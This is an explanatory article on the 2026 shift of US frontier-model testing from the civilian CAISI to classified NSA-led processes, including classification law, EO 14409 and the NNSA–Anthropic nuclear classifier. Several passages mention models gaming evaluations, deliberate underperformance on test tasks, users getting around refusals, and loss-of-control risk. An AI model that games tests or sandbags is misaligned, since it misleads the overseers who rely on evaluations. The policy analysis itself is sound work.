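# The move of frontier AI oversight into classified national-security channels

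## Who tests frontier models and what classification means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government oversight of them consists of testing a model, deciding what its developer and users may do with it, telling the people it affects, and correcting mistakes in any of these. In the United States, a civilian centre in the Department of Commerce was at first the main tester and sometimes published its findings. In 2026, much of the work moved to a classified process under the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence, code-making and code-breaking. People disagree about whether it belongs there.

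Governments test these models because nobody can tell from a new model's design what it will be able to do. Training that makes a model good at repairing software also makes it better at finding the flaws an attacker needs, and developers learn how much better only by testing it. The companies run such tests, but they lack the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons and foreign hackers, and they have a commercial interest in the results. In November 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the Commerce centre, announced a testing taskforce. Its fields included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

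Oversight has four parts: testing a model, deciding what to do about the results, telling the people affected, and correcting mistakes. Suppose that a new model can write a working attack on the software in which many hospitals keep patient records. Testers find this out by writing tasks, running the model on them and judging the results. Somebody must then decide whether the developer should hold the model back, release it with the skill blocked, or give it early to the software's makers so that they can repair the flaw. The makers and the hospitals need to know about the finding, and perhaps the public does too. The testers may also be wrong, because they attacked an outdated version of the software or because the model found a way to pass the test without doing the task (the Commerce centre's research blog has an article on cheating in such evaluations). Somebody then has to notice the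 error and be able to get the finding changed.

Any one of these functions can move into secret channels while the others stay outside. An agency could keep its test questions secret but publish its verdict, or test openly and decide in private. In April 2026, the Commerce centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and NIST published findings on its website, so civilian bodies did both the testing and the informing. *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the benchmark is classified and the NSA's Director controls the decision on which models count as "covered frontier models". This arrangement doesn't settle how much the public is told afterwards.

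### How classification works

Most US government secrets begin with an official's decision. Presidents have usually made the rules, and Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, wrote the set that federal nuclear regulations still cited in July 2026. An official with the authority to classify must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The expected harm fixes the level:

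- Confidential, for damage
- Secret, for serious damage
- Top Secret, for "exceptionally grave damage"

The information must also fall into one of eight categories. These include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, so the results of a serious cyber test fit easily.

The government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information, or if the information was produced by or for the government. A company's private tests of its own model would therefore ordinarily fall outside the classification system, leaving the company free to discuss them. If the NSA ran nearly the same test, the results could be classified, and the testers would then not be free to discuss them.

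To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance (formally, a favourable ruling on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Whoever holds the information decides whether the person needs to know it. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle an engineer at one AI company to see what the government found in a competitor's model. A procedure is a classified channel when the law restricts its methods, results or decisions to people who meet these conditions.

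In the hospital case, if the testers' finding is Secret, the person who runs the hospital's computers almost certainly cannot read it. But in an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Obama also told agencies to prepare unclassified versions, or to confine the classified part to an addendum, whenever practicable. A public warning is therefore still possible after a classified test, but someone with access to the finding has to choose to write it.

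Classification also makes errors harder to correct. Obama barred officials from classifying information to conceal error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and told them to leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt about the need to classify it. People with authorised access may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, and the agency may refuse to confirm that the document exists if its existence is secret. Both procedures only review whether a finding should be secret, so they don't help someone who thinks the finding is wrong.

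Eventual declassification doesn't help much. Officials set a declassification date when they classify information. If they can't settle on an earlier date, the default is 10 years, and the usual maximum is 25. They are supposed to declassify information sooner if it no longer meets the standard for classification. But a frontier model is out of date within a year or so, and a test result released after 10 years will be mainly of historical interest.

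### Restricted Data

Nuclear secrets follow a different rule, under which information is "born classified", meaning classified from the moment it is created. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces this rule to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, where it applied to all atomic-energy information. Congress wrote the rule into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 under the name Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since released.

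The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) treats new information that fits this definition as classified until the head of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. Other national-security information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data also has no automatic expiry date.

Taken literally, the definition would cover much of a physics course, so the regulations presume that basic science, civilian power reactors (apart from enrichment technology) and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. They presume the opposite for detailed weapon designs, the weak points of US weapons and the critical steps in making nuclear material. An AI model can explain fission to a schoolchild without coming close to classified information, but problems can arise when its answers become more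 detailed.

It is not obvious how these rules apply to a chatbot's answer. The definition depends on subject matter, regardless of who or what produced the text. But when private parties generate information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice of the decision. Either official seems unlikely to do this for each troubling paragraph that a commercial model writes.

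Under a second rule that bears directly on testing, people with access to Restricted Data "must not confirm or expand upon" the accuracy or classification status of suspected nuclear secrets in the open literature, because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. The people best able to assess a model's answers are therefore the least free to discuss their assessments. For example, a weapons physicist who told an AI company that its model had got a component right would be giving the kind of confirmation the rule is meant to prevent.

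### The bodies that do the testing

The Commerce centre has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* records the change and his complaint about "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", a change that TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* treats as mostly branding. The centre's name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though a news item on its website about the Chinese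 model GLM-5.2 still uses the name CAISI.

Observers read the 2025 change in opposite ways. The Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* presents it as a sharp break with the Biden years. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Both are partly right, because the testing survived but the new mission directed it to "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre was also to assess foreign models and resist foreign regulation of American technology. The 2026 renaming changed far less. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word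 that of 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI". In both versions the centre is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on the rest.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, making five companies that give the government early access to their models. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

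Developers commonly give testers access to a model before release. This allows pre-deployment testing, when flaws are cheaper to fix than after millions of people are using the product. Developers also commonly provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model will usually refuse to help with a nerve agent, so testers can learn little from it about whether the model is capable of helping. They want to measure that capability because users sometimes get around refusals, and anyone who stole the model could remove them.

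All of this testing is voluntary. Trump's June order rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, contrasts this passage with earlier talk among officials of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage because developers can choose not to take part. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, so not everything the government has done has been voluntary for developers.

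According to the same briefing, CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests. Much civilian testing was therefore unpublished from the start, though it was not classified. The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments.

Security agencies were also involved early, and the NSA helped with testing well before it led any of it. The civilian institute chaired the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), formed in November 2024. Its founding members included the NSA, other parts of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. They agreed to develop test methods together and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its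 weaknesses). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

The NSA breaks into foreign communications and protects American ones. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 making the NSA's Director the national manager for national security systems, the networks that carry the government's military, intelligence and classified work. Under the memorandum, the Director can issue emergency directives to other agencies. The NSA's AI Security Center works with industry to protect data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

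The Energy Department has the expertise on nuclear questions. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for US nuclear weapons, and scientists at its weapons laboratories know which details of a bomb design are right. A civilian tester without access to Restricted Data can ask a model how to build a weapon but cannot judge whether the answer is correct. TRAINS also includes laboratories that do broader scientific work, such as the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

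The usual comparison outside the United States is the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a civilian body that tests frontier models and publishes many of its results.

### Four positions on where oversight belongs

Supporters of classified testing argue that the questions and answers in a serious weapons or cyber test are themselves dangerous, and that the experts who can judge them already work in secret. Supporters of civilian testing want a body outside the security services to run the tests and publish the results, so that others can act on them and catch errors. People who take a middle position accept secret tests if someone outside the testing agency can check them and the public learns the main conclusions. The most far-reaching proposal is for the government to run the development of the most capable models itself, which would place oversight inside a state project.

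Much of the disagreement is about whether secrecy reduces the danger. Keeping a flaw secret can stop criminals from learning how to exploit it, but can also leave the people who would fix it without a warning. The government is also eager to use the products it now judges. On 5 June 2026, three days after the order on classified benchmarks, Trump directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff.

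People also dispute whether security agencies look for the right risks. The new benchmark measures cyber capability, which is what a spy agency understands best. Some researchers worry more about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. A hacking test cannot settle whether a model would do that. Finally, people disagree about why oversight has become more secret. If the main reason is that models have become more dangerous, secrecy may be a reasonable response and will probably increase as they improve. But a different administration could reverse it before models become safer if it resulted mainly from politics or rivalry between agencies.

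## How United States testing moved to the National Security Agency in 2026

Classified testing of frontier models was official US policy before 2026, but a civilian body had the main role. In October 2024, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the Commerce Department's institute, which later became CAISI, the developers' primary contact in the government. The institute was also to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (roughly, what a model can do without a person directing it). Where appropriate, testers were also to consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

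Biden assigned tests that required classified information to the agencies that held it. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, working mainly through the NNSA, had the same deadline to develop tests of nuclear and radiological risk, and these tests could use Restricted Data. The NNSA had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of having a model in a suitably secure setting. Where appropriate, it also had to test the model after fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities the ordinary version lacks. For chemical and biological threats, Biden asked for a pilot project and a roadmap towards classified tests. The roadmap had to address the risk that somebody would mistake such tests for weapons research.

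Any agency that tested a model, including the NSA, was to share its findings with the civilian institute at the Commerce Department within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute was to be the primary channel for telling the developer.

The memorandum's testing provisions didn't require the institute to publish its findings on particular models. The institute's yearly summary of findings went to the President and, as appropriate, to other agencies. So when the institute did publish an evaluation, it was following a practice that a later administration could stop without repealing anything.

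Biden wrote the memorandum to carry out his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The institute and its agreements with developers outlasted that order.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements provide for evaluations before release and for "targeted research". NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan.

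The new element was secrecy. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, which are rooms or networks approved for secret material, so testers can use secret questions there. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models *will* be tested in such environments. In both accounts, CAISI, the civilian centre, was still in charge. In early May, it was preparing to take part in classified work itself, which would have blurred the 2024 division of labour without giving the NSA control.

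The announcement stayed on the Commerce Department's website for less than a week. On Monday 11 May, Reuters found that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's general site, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. In June, unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Neither article reports that the agreements ended.

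### Section 3 of the June order

Trump signed that order, EO 14409, on 2 June. Its third section, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring their models to the government.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for both jobs. The Defense Department acts through the Director of the NSA. Homeland Security acts through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of services such as power grids and hospitals.

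| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | Treasury; Defense, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's assistant for science and technology; Commerce, through NIST |
| Make the "determination" on covered frontier models | The Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; the Director of CISA; others from the Defense Department as appropriate |
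| Design the voluntary framework | The same three departments, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |

The order is unclear about what the Director of the NSA decides. It tells the three departments to "determine the threshold" above which a model counts as covered, then assigns "such a determination" to the Director. Read strictly, this means the Director chooses the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray and most accounts of the order read it as giving the Director the final decision on whether a model qualifies. Both readings could be right, in which case the Director sets the threshold and also decides which models exceed it.

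Trump's order gives NIST, the parent of CAISI, a smaller role than it had under Biden's 2024 memorandum, when the NSA tested in coordination with the civilian institute and sent its results there. The order doesn't mention CAISI. Officials must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they build the benchmark and design the framework. But the NSA makes the determination, and neither Commerce nor NIST is on the list of those its Director consults about it.

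The benchmark is also narrower than the 2024 programme, since it measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Other agencies may still test it, but section 3 gives them no procedure for this.

The framework gives a developer three voluntary options, in line with the order's clause against compulsory licensing. The developer can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, with terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so they can use it to better secure critical infrastructure.

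The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. The chosen partners then have the model to themselves for a second period, for which the order sets no length, and the developer decides when to release it to the public after that. This timing is easy to get wrong. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), for instance, describes access for up to 30 days before models are "released", which most readers would take to mean released to the public.

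### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that, like the one in the hospital example, can write working attacks on patient-record software, and suppose the company cooperates at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company asks whether the model is covered | Nothing, unless the company chooses to talk |
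| 2 | Government testers run the classified benchmark | Nothing: the benchmark and the threshold are secret |
| 3 | The NSA's Director finds that the model is covered | Nothing: officials may share the assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order requires no public notice |
| 4 | The government has access for up to 30 days | Nothing: nondisclosure terms apply |
| 5 | Chosen partners, such as the maker of the records software, get the model | No official list of partners; the company may announce a limited release |
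| 6 | The company releases the model to everyone | The model itself, and whatever the company publishes about its own tests |

Because the criteria are secret, the company may not know before stage 1 whether its model meets them, as Ropes & Gray point out. Nobody outside the government could comment on the criteria, as outsiders often can on federal standards. The company can run its own hacking tests, but it can't compare the scores with a threshold it hasn't seen. A cautious company will therefore bring in models that turn out to be below the threshold. The order sets no time limit on stages 1 to 3, so if the testers are busy, the company must either wait or go ahead without an answer.

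During the access period, the company may have to answer probing questions about the model's architecture and training data, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company also has to trust the government to protect this information, because federal systems that hold such details for several leading models are an attractive target for spies.

The order is silent on what follows if the testers dislike what they find. They can urge the company to block the hospital attacks or to wait while the software's maker writes a patch. Nothing in section 3 lets them insist, and the company may go to its partners after 30 days with the model unchanged. (Whether officials have other ways to insist is a separate matter, since there are reports that the government did hold models back in 2026.)

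An error, such as a test run on outdated records software, would be hard to correct. The company can complain, but the order provides no appeal and states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Outside experts, who might have spotted the mistake, would never learn that a finding exists.

The hospital may still benefit. Another part of the order directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse, which the administration named Gold Eagle, to find software flaws and coordinate how patches are distributed. The hospital could therefore receive a patch for its records system without learning which model had prompted it.

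The public sees only a product launch and cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold, exceeded it and was examined by the government for a month, or was never brought in for testing.

### CAISI stops publishing

In June, while officials were setting up this procedure, people familiar with the matter said that CAISI, the existing source of public findings, had been told to stop publishing its assessments of models while the order was implemented. According to the Hindustan Times account, the instruction came from administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The article doesn't quote a written instruction. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied one on the record, saying that the whole government was working together on the President's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

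Later reporting confirms that CAISI stopped publishing its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, treats the halt as a fact, and members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The Associated Press reported the halt on 8 November, in an article that Broadband Breakfast published as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Accounts of who gave the instruction, and why, still rest on anonymous sources.

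The same unnamed people described a dispute over who should control testing. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted security to count for more in judging models, and the order was a victory for them. Some other officials were annoyed because they thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by anyone would slow companies down. OpenAI spoke up for CAISI. The passage on AI threats in Trump's 5 June directive to the security agencies mentions security officials but not CAISI.

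The Hindustan Times and Transformer both report, again citing unnamed sources, that CAISI's staff kept evaluating models internally. But its leadership was unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year.

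The stated reason for the halt was that the order was still being put into effect, which suggested that the halt was temporary. But officials finished the framework by 1 August, and CAISI had still not resumed in November. One possible exception is an item on the centre's website about the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If CAISI issued it after June, the halt was applied less strictly to foreign models than to American ones. That would make some sense, because the new procedure depends on developers' cooperation, and the government does not lose goodwill among American companies by criticising a Chinese model.

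CAISI's findings might also have reached the public through developers, who often describe outside tests in the system cards they publish with new models. This doesn't seem to have happened either. Transformer looked at OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none credited to CAISI. CAISI may still have found vulnerabilities that the companies were unable to mention.

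### A finished framework that nobody outside could read

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. The official would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Policymakers had expected to read it because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The Next Web also drew this distinction at the time. The official responded that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

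OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft of the framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly applies to proprietary models, which would exclude models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Although the framework was officially complete, officials were still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

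On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text, as it explains in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government's reply of 30 October is the most informative document to have emerged so far, although it hands over nothing. Federal agencies that refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act can be required to list what they are keeping back, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. It has 30 records totalling 60 pages:

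- a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release

Those 28 messages are evidence that the procedure was already in use. Officials were clearing partners for at least one covered model by 25 June, about three weeks after Trump signed the order and five weeks before the date on the framework. The government argues that the names on the list come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, so the selection seems to start from companies that already do business with the developer. A hospital-software maker that isn't a customer could have a harder time being selected, even if it badly needs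 the warning.

The government cites several exemptions for withholding the framework, including Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information. In August the White House had described the framework as unclassified. The cited exemptions don't show whether some of it was already classified then or was classified later. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and reports that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and the framework was still unpublished.

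### The NSA, the White House and the Super Intelligence Force

In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That goes further than the order, which provides for access only to covered models, and only from developers who agree to give it. One innocent explanation is that the NSA can't tell which models exceed its threshold without testing some that don't, and a model that a company never submits might exceed it. Still, seeing every model before release would give the agency a much larger role than examining a few dangerous ones for a month.

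On 4 October Trump gave another intelligence official a major role in AI policy. He announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The article lists no members from Commerce or NIST.

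Trump described the Force's task as coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in the technology and protect Americans' interests, and said that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. He did not mention running evaluations or taking over the NSA's decision on covered models, so it would be a mistake to treat the Force as a new testing body. The White House has since said that Trump formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. If that report is published, it could make some official findings about risk public again, but a general report on risks is not the same as results on a particular model.

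The most recent change to CAISI itself is also the least well documented. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. CAISI formally remains part of NIST and the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could tone down findings the industry dislikes, while others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre more money and attention. Either is possible, but outsiders would find it hard to tell what had happened because CAISI publishes almost nothing.

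In mid-November the government's scheme was still voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November to make reviews mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review the models for chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but a developer could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

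## The case for classified testing, with nuclear knowledge as the example

Supporters of classified testing argue that a tester must ask the right questions and know the right answers to find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, and that for some weapons both are secret. They also argue that only people with security clearances can mark the answers, that publishing a pass mark would help the wrong people, and that the security agencies already have the experts and secure computers. Nuclear weapons are their best example, and the NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk since 2024.

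### Questions that are dangerous to publish

A useful test of a model's nuclear knowledge has to distinguish being able to carry out a step in the work from having read about it. Textbook questions can't do this, because a model that answers them has shown only that its training data included the textbook. The questions that make a test useful therefore also show a would-be bomb-maker what they most need to learn, and the marking scheme supplies the answers. Even the results could help a bomb-maker. If testers reported that a model was reliable on one stage of the work and hopeless on another, a group planning to use it would know when to trust it and when to look for a human expert.

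A model's answers become sensitive once an expert marks them right or wrong. Suppose a model gives ten different accounts of the same step and one of them is right. A reader who can't tell which one is right learns little, but an expert's marks would show them. The ban on confirming suspected nuclear secrets exists for this reason.

In other fields, testers sometimes avoid the problem by asking about something harmless that needs similar skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes one such test, which used "creative biology" questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio about engineering harmless organisms. The model scored 52%, while people with doctorates in biology scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic could not say how a score on harmless questions translates into an ability to design weapons, or where a pass mark should lie, and it treated the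 test as a weak signal. Supporters of secret testing can fairly cite this as a drawback of using safe questions.

### Who can mark the answers

OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model for nuclear and radiological risk was limited because it used no classified information or Restricted Data. Based on that assessment, OpenAI believed that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it warned that it had been unable to assess certain steps, and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

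The industry as a whole has reached a similar view. The Frontier Model Forum, through which the leading developers share safety work, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that without realistic information about threats and weak points, developers struggle to work out how harm could occur, design good tests, or decide what score should worry them.

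Some of the information developers lack is intelligence about other countries. In 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons covered models that could raise a second-rank state weapons programme to the level of a first-rank one. To judge this, a tester needs to know what the second-rank programmes can already do and where they get stuck. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, but less clearly than the company would have liked, and said its understanding was limited partly by "information access restrictions". A civilian tester with excellent biologists but no access to intelligence would have the same difficulty.

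### Whether to publish the pass mark

Supporters also want to keep the threshold secret. A foreign developer who knew it could aim for the level of ability the United States considers dangerous. An American developer might aim just below that level, or train a model to do badly on the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

Public test problems do end up in training data, even when nobody intends to cheat. Anthropic had to correct the Opus 4.5 system card on the day it came out because a chart showed scores on the public problems of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test made of visual puzzles. The company had said it trained only on the public practice problems, but it had also trained on the public test problems. It replaced the scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

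The correction was possible because the organisation behind the test had held some problems back, without relying on classification law. Ordinary confidentiality is often enough to keep test problems from leaking, but it wouldn't be enough for a serious test of nuclear knowledge, because people without clearances can't lawfully hold the material.

Knowing a threshold is much less useful to an adversary without the test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons as the point where a model can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A hostile government learns almost nothing from that definition, and would learn about as little from a threshold score of 70 on a test nobody has seen. So the argument for a secret threshold is strong only where developers could also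 obtain or reconstruct the questions. Secrecy also has the drawback already described, that honest companies can't tell whether their models are over the threshold.

### From classified red-teaming to a commercial safeguard

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. That April, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was to run until February 2025. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called her agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for such work. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy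 at Anthropic, agreed that the government knew things the company needed.

Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic published what the specialists found. Anthropic's staff may not know much of it, because the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and the company does not run its own tests of its models' nuclear knowledge.

After a year of red-teaming, the partners set out to build a safeguard called a classifier, a second AI system that reads conversations and labels them, much as a spam filter labels email. It was meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from the far more common ones about reactors, medicine, history or policy. Anthropic describes two obstacles. The NNSA could not share secrets to explain what counted as worrying, and Anthropic could not let government staff sort through real conversations because it had to protect its users' data.

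The NNSA dealt with its side of the problem by writing a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. It drew on the red-teaming but prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Such a list gives away much less than a marking scheme, because labeling a question "concerning" reveals something about the topic and perhaps the asker's purpose, but not whether any particular answer is correct.

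Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without using customers' conversations, the company took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, some harmful and some innocent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

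In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly. Anthropic was already running the classifier experimentally on a share of real Claude traffic when it announced the system in August 2025.

The results were less clear-cut in real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude as part of their routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running.

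Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build something similar with the NNSA. The Forum now has a nuclear programme, which its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes as joint work on threats, tests and safeguards. Its January 2026 update mentions classifiers as a possible safeguard but names no second developer that has built one with the NNSA. It also lists shared tests that need no classified information as future work.

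This collaboration is good evidence for the case for classified testing. Government specialists used secret knowledge to improve a commercial safeguard, and ordinary users benefited without anyone publishing a secret. A civilian tester without access to Restricted Data could also have built a classifier, but they would have had to guess what to look for.

### What outsiders can work out from the published figures

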